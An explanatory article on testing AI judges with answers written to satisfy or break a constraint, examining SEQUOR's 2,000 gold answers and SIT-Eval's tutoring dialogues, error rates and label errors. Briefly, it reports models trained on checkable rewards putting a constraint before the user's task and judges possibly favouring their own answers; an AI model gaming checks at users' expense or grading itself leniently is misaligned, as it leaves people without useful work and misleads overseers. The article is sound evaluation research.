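# Answers written to satisfy or violate a constraint, as ground truth for testing AI judges

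## Model judges, constraints and answers with known labels

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to know how often the models follow instructions. One such instruction is "Answer in at most 100 words." This is a *constraint*, a requirement on the form, style, content or conduct of an answer, which the answer either satisfies or violates. To learn how often a model satisfies a constraint, someone has to check many answers. Developers increasingly give that job to a *judge*, another language model that they ask whether each answer satisfies the constraint.

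Researchers use model judges mainly to save labour. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests each model on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, or 70,000 answers. At a minute an answer, one reader would need nearly 1,200 hours to grade them. RAND, the American research institute, names the cost and slowness of expert grading as the obstacle to large-scale evaluation. Simple programs are fast, but they handle free text badly. Chat models are wordy, so a program that looks for an exact match will fail correct answers because of their wording.

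The 100-word limit is a useful example because anyone can check the true answer by counting, so a judge's mistakes are easy to see. In practice, a program can do that counting without a judge. But people also give chatbots instructions that a program can't check, such as to be snarky or to write as if to a child.

### Why the judge needs a test of its own

A judge's errors distort the scores of every model it grades. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on answers to 400 trivia questions. The task was so clear that individual human graders matched the majority human verdict about 98.5% of the time. Some AI judges agreed with people on more than 90% of the answers but still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one.

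Those judges are now old, but newer ones need testing too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, some released as recently as March 2026, on three public test sets. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth on one set and twentieth on another. The judges mostly chose the better of two answers, so their rankings don't apply to checking constraints. But a judge that checks constraints may also do well on one kind of material and badly on another.

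Most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives stricter advice in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

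To test a judge, a tester needs answers for which the right verdict is already known. A *gold answer* is an answer whose label, "satisfies" or "violates", the tester treats as correct, although the label may still be wrong.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the constraint is the 100-word limit and the judge reads one answer. Four things can happen.

| | The answer has 100 words or fewer (satisfies) | The answer has more than 100 words (violates) |
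|---|---|---|
| **Judge's verdict: "satisfied"** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Judge's verdict: "violated"** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A *false rejection* is a verdict of "violated" on an answer that satisfies the constraint. A *false acceptance* is a verdict of "satisfied" on an answer that violates it. Each has a rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all answers that satisfy the constraint
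- false acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ all answers that violate it
- overall accuracy = correct verdicts of both kinds ÷ all answers

"True positive rate" has different meanings in the literature, depending on whether a correct answer or a failure counts as the positive case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it, along with "sensitivity", for the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, which is one minus the false rejection rate. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide on hamel.dev, counts a failure as the positive case, so its true positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge rejects, or one minus the false acceptance rate.

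Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge wrongly rejects answers that satisfy the constraint or wrongly accepts answers that violate it. For example, a test might give a strict judge and a lenient one the same 200 answers with known labels, 100 within the word limit and 100 over it.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections (of 100) | 18 | 2 |
| False acceptances (of 100) | 2 | 18 |
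| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The two judges are equally accurate on a batch with as many good answers as bad. Suppose both then grade 1,000 answers from a model that keeps to the limit 80% of the time. The strict judge accepts 656 of the 800 good answers and 4 of the 200 bad ones, for a reported compliance rate of 66%. The lenient judge accepts 784 and 36, for a rate of 82%, so a developer would draw different conclusions about the same model depending on the judge. The judges' accuracies also differ on this batch, at 85.2% and 94.8%, because it holds more good answers than bad.

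In symbols, if θ is the true share of answers that satisfy the constraint, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate, then the share that the judge will accept, on average, is

θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*a*,

and its accuracy is 1 − θ*r* − (1 − θ)*a*. The accepted share equals the true one only when θ = *a*/(*a* + *r*). Below that point the judge flatters the model, and above it the judge marks the model down. For the lenient judge the crossing lies at 90%; for the strict judge it lies at 10%, so that judge understates nearly every model worth testing. Given good estimates of both rates, one can work backwards from the reported share to the true one, and formulas for doing so exist. That is a practical reason for publishing the two rates separately, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends.

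Which error is worse depends on the job. If a company wants to catch the rare reply that breaks a safety rule, false acceptances are the worse error. But in 1,000 replies of which 10 break the rule, the strict judge would catch nearly all 10 and also flag about 178 harmless ones, which somebody would have to read.

Accuracy can be misleading when a test set is lopsided. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labelled 653 constraints on model answers as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and marked 555 of them as satisfied. A judge that always returned "satisfied" would therefore score 85% while catching no violations. One advantage of writing test answers to order is that the tester can include as many violating answers as compliant ones.

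### Where the labels come from

There are four ways to get labeled answers. They differ in the resources they require and in what the tester has to assume without checking.

**People read natural answers.** A *natural answer* is one that a model gave while trying to do the task, with no instruction to fail. The tester collects these answers and has people decide whether each one satisfies the constraint. This takes skilled readers' time, and it assumes that they read carefully and understand the constraint in the same way. hamel.dev advises labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure the judge should detect, which is a lot of labelling for a product with a dozen rules. Violations may also be scarce. *MCJudgeBench* deliberately used answers from a small model to get enough of them, because stronger models tended to do uniformly well.

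**A program checks the answer.** For the 100-word limit, this takes one line of code and costs almost nothing per answer, but the label is reliable only if the code tests the same thing as the constraint. Even a word count can be ambiguous (is "well-known" one word or two?), and rigid checks can reject correct answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The larger problem is that programs are best suited to the constraints that least need a model judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores some of its constraints with functions but uses a model judge for those that depend on meaning or on business and legal rules.

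**A model writes the answers on request.** The tester gives a model, called the *generator*, a task and a constraint and asks for two answers, one that obeys the constraint and one that breaks it. The two answers form a *contrastive pair*. SEQUOR is the standard example. The tester labels each answer by the instruction that produced it, without having to read it. For example, if the constraint is a 100-word limit and the tester told the generator to exceed it, the answer is labelled a violation. This is called a *label by construction*. Each pair takes two requests to a model, and the labels are correct only if the generator followed its instructions.

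**Someone puts a fault into a correct answer.** The tester starts with an answer known to be good and has a person, a model or a program edit it to break the constraint, for example by padding an 80-word reply with 40 words of filler. This requires a stock of good answers and the work of editing them. The method assumes that the original was sound and that the edit broke the constraint. Ideally, the edit changes nothing else that might alert the judge. These labels also come from construction. *Planted violations* are violations that someone puts into an answer on purpose, whether by prompt, by rewriting or by program.

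### What the instruction cannot guarantee

Researchers test constraint-following because models often fail at it. It is therefore odd to assume that the generator followed its instructions. If it tries to stay within a 100-word limit but writes 104 words, the answer is labeled "satisfies" but violates the constraint. The opposite error occurs when it tries to exceed the limit but stops at 95. A gold answer that does not match its label is a *label error*.

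Wrong labels can make a judge look worse or better than it is. If 5 of the 100 answers labeled "satisfies" are actually too long, a perfect judge will reject all 5, and the tester will wrongly record a false rejection rate of 5%. A bad judge gets credit whenever its mistake matches a wrong label.

Label errors are probably not equally common in answers meant to satisfy a constraint and answers meant to violate it. Many constraints, such as using no pronouns or writing everything in capitals, apply to every word, so a single slip violates them. For these constraints, label errors are likely to be more common among the answers meant to comply, and a judge would then be wrongly blamed for more false rejections than false acceptances. Other constraints may have the opposite pattern. For example, a generator that has learned always to be polite may not write a convincingly rude answer when asked.

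The usual safeguard is an *audit*, in which people check a sample of the labels. An audit can show that label errors are rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on the sample's size and how the auditors chose it.

### Right labels, wrong answers

The test could mislead even if the auditors read every answer and found no label errors. A generator asked to break the 100-word limit may well write 400 words, since that is the obvious way to do it. A model that tries to keep to the limit and fails will more likely write 108. A judge that estimates length by general impression would catch every 400-word answer but miss most of the 108-word ones, so its false acceptance rate would be zero on the test and very high in use.

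Anyone using such a test needs to check separately whether the labels are right and whether the answers resemble those the judge will evaluate in use. The second check concerns what the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls *external validity*, meaning that results obtained under test conditions carry over to real ones. Correct labels don't guarantee external validity, and tired readers working in a hurry can mislabel even natural answers.

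In a small experiment, Thakur and colleagues gave their judges dummy replies to the trivia questions: always "Yes", always "Sure", or the question repeated back. These replies were wrong by construction, but they were unlike anything a real model would produce. Llama-2 70B, which had agreed with people fairly well on real answers, accepted a significant number of them. The artificial answers therefore made it look worse than it was on ordinary work. The 400-word answers, by contrast, would make a judge look better than it is, and the test score alone is not enough to tell which error has occurred.

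The correction formulas do not remove the difficulty. The method that Lee and colleagues propose for correcting a judge's reported scores allows the share of good answers to differ between the test set and the answers in use, but it assumes that the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers stay the same. If planted violations are easier to spot than natural ones, the error rate on bad answers changes, and the correction uses the wrong rate. Auditing the labels, however thoroughly, cannot reveal this. Testers would need natural answers that people have read and labelled, which is the expense they hoped to avoid by having a model write the answers.

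## SEQUOR: one answer told to obey, one told to disobey

SEQUOR measures whether a chat model keeps following a user's constraint throughout a 50-turn conversation. If the user asks at the start for answers in Dutch, the benchmark records at every turn whether the answer is in Dutch. Before relying on a model judge for this, Canaverde and colleagues tested four candidates on answers from two commercial models that had been told either to follow a constraint or to violate it.

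### Where the constraints came from

Canaverde and colleagues took the constraints from what real people typed in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots on two public websites between April and August 2023. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family extracted every constraint on an answer's language, style, format or numbers (such as its length or how many examples it gives) from the English conversations. Programs then removed duplicates, text in other languages and anything containing a word from a list of obscenities.

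Three model judges screened the remaining constraints: OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct, and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The screening had three filters, each of which tested a constraint on 100 tasks with a threshold of 70%.

- **Satisfiability.** Every judge had to find the constraint applicable to at least 70% of the tasks. "Answer in at most 100 words" passes, while a demand for a Python function fails because it only suits programming questions.
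- **Non-triviality.** Small models answered the tasks without seeing the constraint, and every judge had to find that at least 70% of those answers broke it. This removes constraints like "Answer in proper English", which models satisfy anyway.
- **Objectivity.** Small models answered the tasks with the constraint in the prompt, and the three judges had to return the same verdict on at least 70% of the answers. This is meant to remove constraints like "Write a creative response".

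The remaining pool has 1,446 constraints. Some are plain, such as "Write 2 paragraphs" or "Don't use any pronouns". Others reflect how people were using chatbots in 2023, such as "Respond as an extremely foolish AI made up of if-else phrases."

### Two thousand gold answers

To build the test, Canaverde and colleagues drew 500 constraints and 500 tasks at random and paired them. The tasks are everyday questions that a model had invented for fictional people with various jobs and hobbies. For each pair, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each wrote two answers, one after being explicitly told to satisfy the constraint and one after being explicitly told to violate it. That makes 500 × 2 × 2 = 2,000 gold answers, 1,000 with each label.

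Each answer is labeled according to whether the model was told to obey or disobey the constraint. The paper reports a manual inspection of "a subset" of the answers to verify that they behaved as intended, but doesn't give the subset's size.

Each candidate judge then read the answers one at a time, along with the constraint. It could reason first but had to end with a yes-or-no verdict.

The whole gold set took only 2,000 requests to a model. Its 500 constraints are about a third of the pool and include some about tone and character. Every constraint and every task appears equally often with each label, so a judge can't improve its score by habitually answering yes for jokes and no for bullet points.

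### Results for the four judges

The fourth candidate was Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which is related to the Qwen judge above and reasons at length before it answers. The figures are averages over the two generators' answers. "No verdict" means the judge's output contained no readable yes or no.

| Judge | Satisfying answers: accepted | falsely rejected | no verdict | Violating answers: rejected | falsely accepted | no verdict | Correct overall |
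|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 84.9% | 15.1% | 0% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 93.15% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 93.55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 94.85% |

Each half has 1,000 answers, so a tenth of a percentage point is one answer. GPT-oss-120B rejected 115 of the answers labelled as satisfying and accepted 7 of those labelled as violating. All four judges made more false rejections than false acceptances. Even GLM-4.7, the most balanced, made nearly seven false rejections for every false acceptance. The best and worst judges differ by only seven answers on the violating half, so that half barely distinguishes them.

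GLM-4.7 had the best overall score, but Canaverde and colleagues chose GPT-oss-120B for the benchmark because it was nearly as accurate and more efficient. It scored 2.8 points lower than GLM-4.7 on answers written to satisfy the constraint. Efficiency mattered because they had to score 770,000 answers from eleven models, and many answers needed a separate verdict on each of two or three constraints.

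### One long word

Canaverde and colleagues conclude from the table that the judges detect violations more easily than they confirm adherence. The same numbers could also have another cause, as one constraint from the pool illustrates: "All words in responses do not exceed nine letters in length."

Suppose that the task is to explain how to look after tomato plants. A generator under orders to obey might write:

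> Water the plants early each morning, give them six hours of sun, and feed them a weak fertilizer every two weeks.

This answer is a good attempt, but it fails because "fertilizer" has ten letters. It still goes into the gold set labeled "satisfies", so a judge that checks every word and rejects the answer is scored as making a false rejection, while a judge that skims and accepts it is scored as correct.

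Under orders to disobey, the same generator might write:

> Consistent irrigation, appropriate fertilization and uninterrupted sunlight significantly strengthen tomatoes.

Seven of the ten words are too long. One would have been enough to make the label correct, and a judge needs to notice only one of the seven.

The difference grows with length. If a generator told to avoid long words still uses one in every 1,000 words on average, about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰) of its 200-word answers would contain none. The other 18% would be wrongly labeled "satisfying". Suppose also that one word in ten in ordinary prose is longer than nine letters. A generator that ignored the constraint would then write 200 words without a violation less than once in a billion tries.

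Some constraints are about as easy to obey as to break, such as "Always say 'Thank you for asking' at the end", and a generator that can write Dutch will hardly fail to "communicate completely in Dutch". But every constraint in the pool passed the non-triviality filter, which kept only those that at least 70% of ordinary answers break. A generator that ignored the instruction to disobey would therefore usually produce a violation anyway, and its label in the violating half of the gold set would still be right. If it ignored the instruction to obey, its label in the satisfying half would usually be wrong.

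### Strict judges or wrong labels

The gap between the columns could mean that the judges reject many good answers, or that many answers labelled "satisfies" are bad and the judges are right to reject them. Both can be partly true. Which explanation accounts for more of the gap matters for SEQUOR's published scores, because GPT-oss-120B produced all of them.

If the first reading is right, the judge has a false rejection rate of 11.5% and a false acceptance rate of 0.7%. It would then give too low a score to every model that satisfies its constraints more than about 6% of the time. A flawless model would score about 88% on a single constraint. SEQUOR counts a turn as a success only if the judge accepts the answer on every active constraint, so with three constraints the flawless model would score about 69%, if the judge's errors on the three are independent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best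 model in the benchmark, ended the three-constraint conversations below 60%, which looks much less severe against a ceiling of 69% than against one of 100%. On the second reading, the ceiling is close to 100% and the scores can be accepted as reported.

SEQUOR's main finding, that accuracy falls as a conversation goes on, is less affected by the judge's errors. If the error rates stay constant, a judge like this one understates a drop in accuracy on a single constraint by about 12%, so the true decline would be slightly steeper than published.

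Label errors alone can't produce these results. Qwen3-235B-Instruct rejected 151 of the "satisfying" answers, and GLM-4.7 rejected 89 from the same set. Qwen therefore rejected at least 62 answers that GLM-4.7 accepted, and one of the two must be wrong about each, whatever the correct label is. Label errors could still change the ranking. If the extra answers that Qwen rejected did violate the constraint, then GLM-4.7 came top partly because it missed more violations.

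The filters could also let in label errors. In the satisfiability filter, the judges answer four questions about the constraint and the task, such as whether the constraint suits the kind of output the task requires, but they don't look at any answers. The other two filters do look at answers, but a constraint that nobody can satisfy passes both, because every ordinary answer breaks it and the judges agree every time that it is broken. For example, the pool includes "Use any and every figurative language possible". No answer can literally do that, so a judge that reads the constraint literally will reject whatever the generator writes. Another constraint asks for a reply in three voices, one of them "unethical, no bounds", and a commercial generator may well decline to supply it in full.

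One of SEQUOR's tests starts with a single constraint and adds a second at turn 11 and a third at turn 21. The paper's appendix reports that the accuracy of Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, fell by 93.5 percentage points between the first turn and the last, so it must have started at 93.5% or higher. GPT-oss-120B therefore accepted at least 93.5% of a small model's opening answers, but only 88.3% of the answers that two much stronger models wrote under explicit orders to comply. Canaverde and colleagues don't make this comparison.

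Gemma3-4B's score would be surprising if the judge really rejected 11.5% of all good answers. With 200 conversations in the test, even a flawless model would be expected to get 88%, give or take two or three points, and Gemma3-4B is unlikely to be flawless. Either wrong gold labels or a difference in the constraints would explain the score. In the part of the benchmark where constraints accumulate, they have to be compatible, and the compatible sets of three had passed an extra filter. For at least 70% of tasks, the judges had to agree that some answer satisfied all three constraints. This would have removed any constraint that judges never accept as satisfied. Either way, 11.5% is a poor guide to how often this judge rejects good answers in that part of the benchmark. The rejections probably cluster in certain constraints, but we can't tell which from the published averages.

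### How often the generators miss

The second reading holds only if generators fail fairly often when they try to comply. Tests scored by a program, with no judge involved, provide independent evidence on this. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a set of 300 prompts built from 58 kinds of constraint, each with a Python function that checks it. They deliberately chose hard constraints. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another forbids using any word twice. According to the page on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* dataset, each prompt has one or two constraints, and a model passes it only if it satisfies them all.

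GPT-5.2 passes 75.4% of the prompts, according to a comparison that Alibaba Cloud published with its own Qwen3.5 models. The figure for the other generator, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, depends on whether it reasons before answering. The model comparison site LLMBase, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Non-reasoning) vs GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, gives it 55.1% without reasoning. Reasoning raises the model's score on the overall index of the testing company Artificial Analysis from 28 to 39, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Flash Preview Release* page. Canaverde and colleagues don't say which setting they used, but they note that the model ranked among the best on Artificial Analysis's IFBench leaderboard in February 2026, which suggests the reasoning version. The highest score on that leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, is 83.3%, so even the best generator on it would fail one prompt in six.

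These failure rates are not estimates of SEQUOR's label errors, because IFBench's constraints are harder than most of what users typed into chatbots in 2023, and a prompt with two constraints gives a model two chances to fail. On IFEval, an older and easier set of 25 program-checked constraints, GPT-5.2 scores 94.8% in the same Alibaba Cloud comparison. That score probably overstates its ability, since Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints and do much worse on new ones. GPT-5.2 misses about 5% of the time on constraints that developers have trained for and about 25% on constraints picked to be difficult. SEQUOR's pool, which includes both "Write 2 paragraphs" and "Don't use any pronouns", is plausibly between the two in difficulty. The judges' false rejection rates of 9% to 15% also fall between those two failure rates.

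Models do worse on harder tests, but those results are less relevant to SEQUOR, whose generators had one constraint at a time. In *IFHierBench* (2026), which nests constraints inside one another, Gemini 3 Flash satisfied every constraint in only 33.2% of prompts, and in 6% at the deepest level of nesting.

With these generators, several percent of the answers written to satisfy the constraint would normally be mislabeled, and an error rate near zero would need explaining.

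### The same models in several roles

SEQUOR had already used three of the four candidate judges, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and GLM-4.7, to filter constraints for objectivity. It kept a constraint only if the three mostly agreed about it, so the test leaves out the constraints they disagreed on most. Their scores are probably higher than they would be on an unfiltered sample of what users ask for. This matters little for SEQUOR itself, because the benchmark draws on the same filtered pool, but the 93.55% may not hold for a different set of constraints.

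The judges can also agree and still be wrong, so a constraint passes the filter if all three misread it in the same way. The threshold is loose too. A constraint would stay even if the judges split on 30 answers out of 100, although at least one judge was wrong on each of those 30. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the only candidate that had no part in the filtering, did about as well as the others, which suggests that the filter gave no great advantage to the judges used in it. But it is closely related to one of those judges, so the comparison is not fully independent.

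The judge, GPT-oss-120B, is also one of the eleven models that the benchmark scores, so it grades its own answers and could favour them. The results show no sign of this. Its accuracy fell by 35.5 points over the single-constraint conversations, against an average of 26.1, and it fell further than any other model's when a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns. But GPT-oss-120B could still have graded its own answers too generously, and only outside labels on those answers would show whether it did.

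GPT-5.2 wrote half of the gold answers, which raises a similar question because OpenAI made both that model and GPT-oss-120B. A judge may interpret a related model's writing more accurately. If so, its accuracy would be higher on GPT-5.2's answers than on Gemini's, and the average would hide the difference.

### What the judge sees

The judge's prompt contains the answer and the constraint but not the task. A judge can check "Communicate completely in Dutch" without the task, but for "Make a contextually relevant joke if you can" it has to guess the context from the answer. Another constraint in the pool asks for JSON (a structured data format) with a field called "Question", and the judge can't tell whether the field holds the question the user asked.

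The omission also means that an answer can pass while doing nothing for the user. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice, which no answer can do well on both counts. Many models put the recipe first, while those trained with rewards for satisfying checkable constraints tend to put the constraint first. A SEQUOR judge would pass a useless recipe with no repeated words. Canaverde and colleagues set out to measure adherence alone, so this is a limit of scope rather than a mistake, but it also affects the gold set, because a generator could satisfy the constraint by dropping the task and the judge would have no way to detect this.

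The gold answers come from single exchanges, while the benchmark runs for 50 turns. The long history can't confuse the judge, because in the benchmark too it reads one answer at a time and never sees the conversation. But the answers themselves differ. By turn 40 a model often follows the constraint only in part. It opens with a snarky line and continues in plain prose, or it keeps pronouns out of two paragraphs and uses them in the third. The single-constraint conversations average 41,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 800 per turn including the user's question, which leaves plenty of room to drift. An instruction to disobey gives a model no reason to break the constraint only partly, so a judge's score of 98.8% on the gold answers is weak evidence of how it handles an answer that is snarky for one sentence in ten.

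### What the paper leaves out

The paper prints most of its prompts in the appendix, but it doesn't include the one used to generate the disobeying answers. It does include a template for answering under a constraint ("Address the following task while adhering to the given constraint"), which was used in the filtering stage, but doesn't say whether the same template produced the obeying gold answers. The wording of the missing prompt matters because "Violate this constraint" invites a blatant failure, while "violate it in a way that a hurried reader would miss" would make a much harder test. Without the prompt, readers also can't tell whether the generators were allowed to announce the violation. An answer that begins by saying it will ignore the nine-letter limit would give away the correct verdict.

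Nor does the paper report:

- how many gold answers its authors inspected, how they picked them, and whether they found any wrong labels;
- the judges' results on each generator's answers separately;
- whether the generators reasoned before answering;
- how far the four judges rejected the same answers.

The paper links to a public repository for its code and data but reports none of these things. The second and fourth items would help distinguish the two readings. If wrong labels cause most of the false rejections, all four judges should reject mostly the same answers, and they should reject more from whichever generator follows instructions less well. If the judges' own errors cause most of them, the rejected answers should vary more from judge to judge, unless the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

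Some of the label errors can be found without a judge or a reader, because a short program can check the nine-letter rule, the ban on the word "and", the closing "Thank you for asking" and the limit of 200 characters. Running such programs over the answers told to obey would give a label error rate for that part of the pool, probably the part where slips are most common. For the rest, someone could read the 115 "satisfying" answers that GPT-oss-120B rejected and decide whether each one satisfies its constraint, which would take about two hours at a minute each.

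## SIT-Eval: tutoring replies written to follow or break a rule

In *SIT-Eval* (2026), Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues applied SEQUOR's method to whole conversations between a maths tutor and a student, and published a human audit of the labels. The audit found almost no errors, but the judge disagreed with nearly one label in six.

SIT-Eval is a benchmark for AI tutors. One model plays a school student with a maths problem, the model under test plays the tutor, and a judge decides after each exchange whether the tutor followed the rules for that situation. Real students seldom panic or ask about the weather, so the benchmark picks the student's next action at random, with equal odds, from a list of nine. There are 12 tutoring rules, and each applies only in some situations. In a sample conversation that the paper prints in full, the judge checked these:

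| What the student does | Rules the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Changes the subject | 1 (reveal no new information), 2 (ask one leading question), 6 (don't get distracted) |
| Gives an unclear reply | 1, 2, 4 (ask what the student means) |
| Takes a correct step | 1, 2, 8 (encourage), 10 (confirm that the step is right) |
| Takes a wrong step | 1, 2, 8, 9 (point out the error) |
| Panics | 1, 2, 7 (respond to the emotion) |
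| Is stuck | 2, 3 (reveal information in small portions) |
| Gives the right final answer | 11 (accept it without interrogation), 12 (summarise the solution) |

The other two actions are confusion about something specific and a "nudge". The remaining rule, number 5, tells the tutor to explain or adapt.

SIT-Eval's judge, unlike SEQUOR's, gets the problem, its solution, the conversation so far, all 12 rules and the instruction given to the student. It first checks whether the student carried out that instruction. If not, it gives no verdict on the tutor.

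### How to order a bad reply

To test the judge, Mussabayev and colleagues generated 500 "golden" dialogues in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both the student and the tutor. At each turn the tutor received an instruction about one rule. Half of the replies were written to follow the target rule and half to break it.

The appendix includes the templates for both kinds of reply. Both make the special instruction an absolute priority, even where it goes against common sense or the student's last message. The tutor meant to behave well also gets all 12 rules. The one meant to misbehave gets an "anti-rule" describing the wrong behaviour and three short rules: put the special instruction first, write two or three engaging sentences with emojis, and include one leading question.

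That last requirement is rule 2 of the 12, so a prompt that tells the tutor to break rule 2 by leaking the answer also tells it to obey rule 2. The model has to follow the special instruction over the general one. The requirement for an engaging tone similarly conflicts with an instruction to be cold to a panicking student. If the model made mistakes in the violating half, these cases are likely places to find them.

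For rule 4, the risk is instead that replies written to follow the rule actually break it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually fails to ask an unclear student for clarification. When it took the benchmark as a tutor, it asked 2% of the time with only a short general prompt and 47% of the time with all 12 rules in its prompt. An instruction about that one rule must help, but the paper doesn't give label errors by rule, so it's unclear how much.

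### Bad replies stay in the conversation

Each reply becomes part of the history for the next turn. In the golden dialogue printed in the paper, Gerald and Julia divide $100 in the ratio 3:2, Gerald spends $10, and the student must find how much Gerald has left. At turn 2 the student doesn't understand. The tutor, told to break rule 4, explains that Gerald gets three parts and Julia two, then asks for the total number of parts instead of asking what is unclear. At turn 3 the student offers to add 3 and 2, a correct step that the tutor had almost spelled out in its bad reply.

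The correct label can also depend on the conversation history. At turn 6 the student panics but suggests that 100 ÷ 5 might be 20. The tutor confirms it, says that Gerald gets three parts and asks how much money that makes. This reply is labeled "violates rule 1". At turn 7 the student asks about the weather. The tutor repeats that each part is $20 and that Gerald gets three parts, then asks the same question. This reply is labeled "follows rule 1".

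Both labels can be right, because the question about Gerald's share was new at turn 6 and the tutor had already given it away by turn 7. To tell the two replies apart, a judge has to work out from the earlier turns what the student already knew, which is harder than spotting a missing "Thank you for asking". It also has to follow a tutor who leaks at one turn and behaves perfectly at the next because the special instructions keep changing, whereas a real model's failures are more regular.

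### One label, several rules

A reply written to break one rule may keep or break the others. The turn 2 reply breaks rule 4, as instructed, but keeps rule 2 because it ends with one leading question. It arguably also breaks rule 1, because it tells the student what the ratio means. The testers would have been wrong about rule 2 if they had marked the reply as bad on every rule, and probably wrong about rule 1 if they had marked it as good on every rule except rule 4.

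Mussabayev and colleagues do not say whether or how they labelled the untargeted rules. They appear to have left them out. The judge gave 3,145 verdicts on the 500 dialogues, or 6.3 per dialogue. That is about one per turn if these dialogues are about as long as those in a benchmark run, where 100 dialogues have 650 turns, or 6.5 each. If the judge had checked as many rules per turn as it did in the printed benchmark conversation (29 in ten turns), it would have given more than 9,000 verdicts. The printed golden dialogue also lists a single rule for each turn.

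Leaving out the untargeted rules keeps doubtful labels out of the test, but it also makes the test easier, because the judge is always asked about the rule that the generator was told to follow or break. A judge that could detect that something was wrong with a reply, but not identify what, could answer "violated" and be right. In the benchmark, it would then fail a tutor on encouragement because the tutor had revealed a number. To catch this, the testers would have to ask about rules that a bad reply still follows, and they would need labels for those rules from someone who had read the reply.

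### Eleven noisy items

Three experts checked 100 of the golden dialogues and found 0.85% of 1,292 items noisy, which is 11 items. An item can't be a turn, because 100 dialogues contain only about 650 turns. Two items per turn would give almost exactly the right number. The judge's task also has two parts, so the experts probably verified whether the student's message carried out its action and whether the tutor's reply did what the special instruction demanded. (The abstract gives 1,292 as the number of conversation turns in the benchmark. That looks like a slip, given the 650 turns per run.)

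On that reading, only half of the items were labels of tutor replies. If all 11 bad items were in that half, the label error rate would still be low, at 1.7% before accounting for sampling error.

The figure's strength as evidence depends on whether the experts knew what the tutor had been told to do. An expert who knows that the tutor was told to reveal new information will look for a leak in the turn 6 reply, find the question about Gerald's share and approve the label. An expert who saw only the rule and the conversation might well decide that the tutor was just moving on to the next step. Confirming that a reply matches its instruction is easier than deciding from scratch whether it follows a rule, which is what the judge has to do.

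### Which error the paper calls positive

The judge agreed with 2,655 of the 3,145 labels, or 84.4%. Earlier, the paper gives the judge's overall accuracy as 92.6%, but 84.4% is the better figure to use because the paper reports the counts for it and repeats it in the conclusion. The conclusion also reports p < 0.00001, but this presumably shows only that the judge did better than random guessing, which would get half of the labels right on an evenly split set.

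The judge made about 344 false positives and 146 false negatives among the 490 disagreements, a ratio of 2.36 to 1. Mussabayev and colleagues describe this imbalance as a bias toward strictness, so "positive" must mean that the judge found a violation, although its output format might suggest that "rule followed" is the positive verdict. A false positive is therefore a reply the judge wrongly rejected, and a false negative is one it wrongly accepted.

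If the labels were split evenly, the false rejection rate was about 22% and the false acceptance rate about 9%. The false rejection rate was also the higher of the two in SEQUOR, although this judge missed far more violations. A judge with these error rates would underestimate how often a tutor follows the rules if the true rate is above about 30%.

The SIT-Eval judge's accuracy on individual rules ranged from 72% to 100%, with rules 1, 3 and 5 below 80%. Rules 1 and 3 concern how much the tutor gives away, which a judge can only decide by keeping track of what the student already knows. The judge doesn't meet the paper's own checklist for people adapting the method, which requires more than 80% on every rule before deployment, or the 85% recommended elsewhere in the same appendix.

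### What 490 disagreements mean

If the audit is right, most of the disagreements are the judge's mistakes. A label error rate of 1.7% would mean that about 54 of the 3,145 labels are wrong. Even if the judge disagreed with all 54, it would still have been wrong more than 430 times, or in about one verdict in seven.

An error rate like that is believable for this model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026) had 12 models judge ordinary answers to IFEval prompts, which a program can also check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched the program's 84% of the time when it answered straight away and 92% when it reasoned first. SIT-Eval's judge has to explain its verdict, which may help, but it applies much vaguer rules than "no commas".

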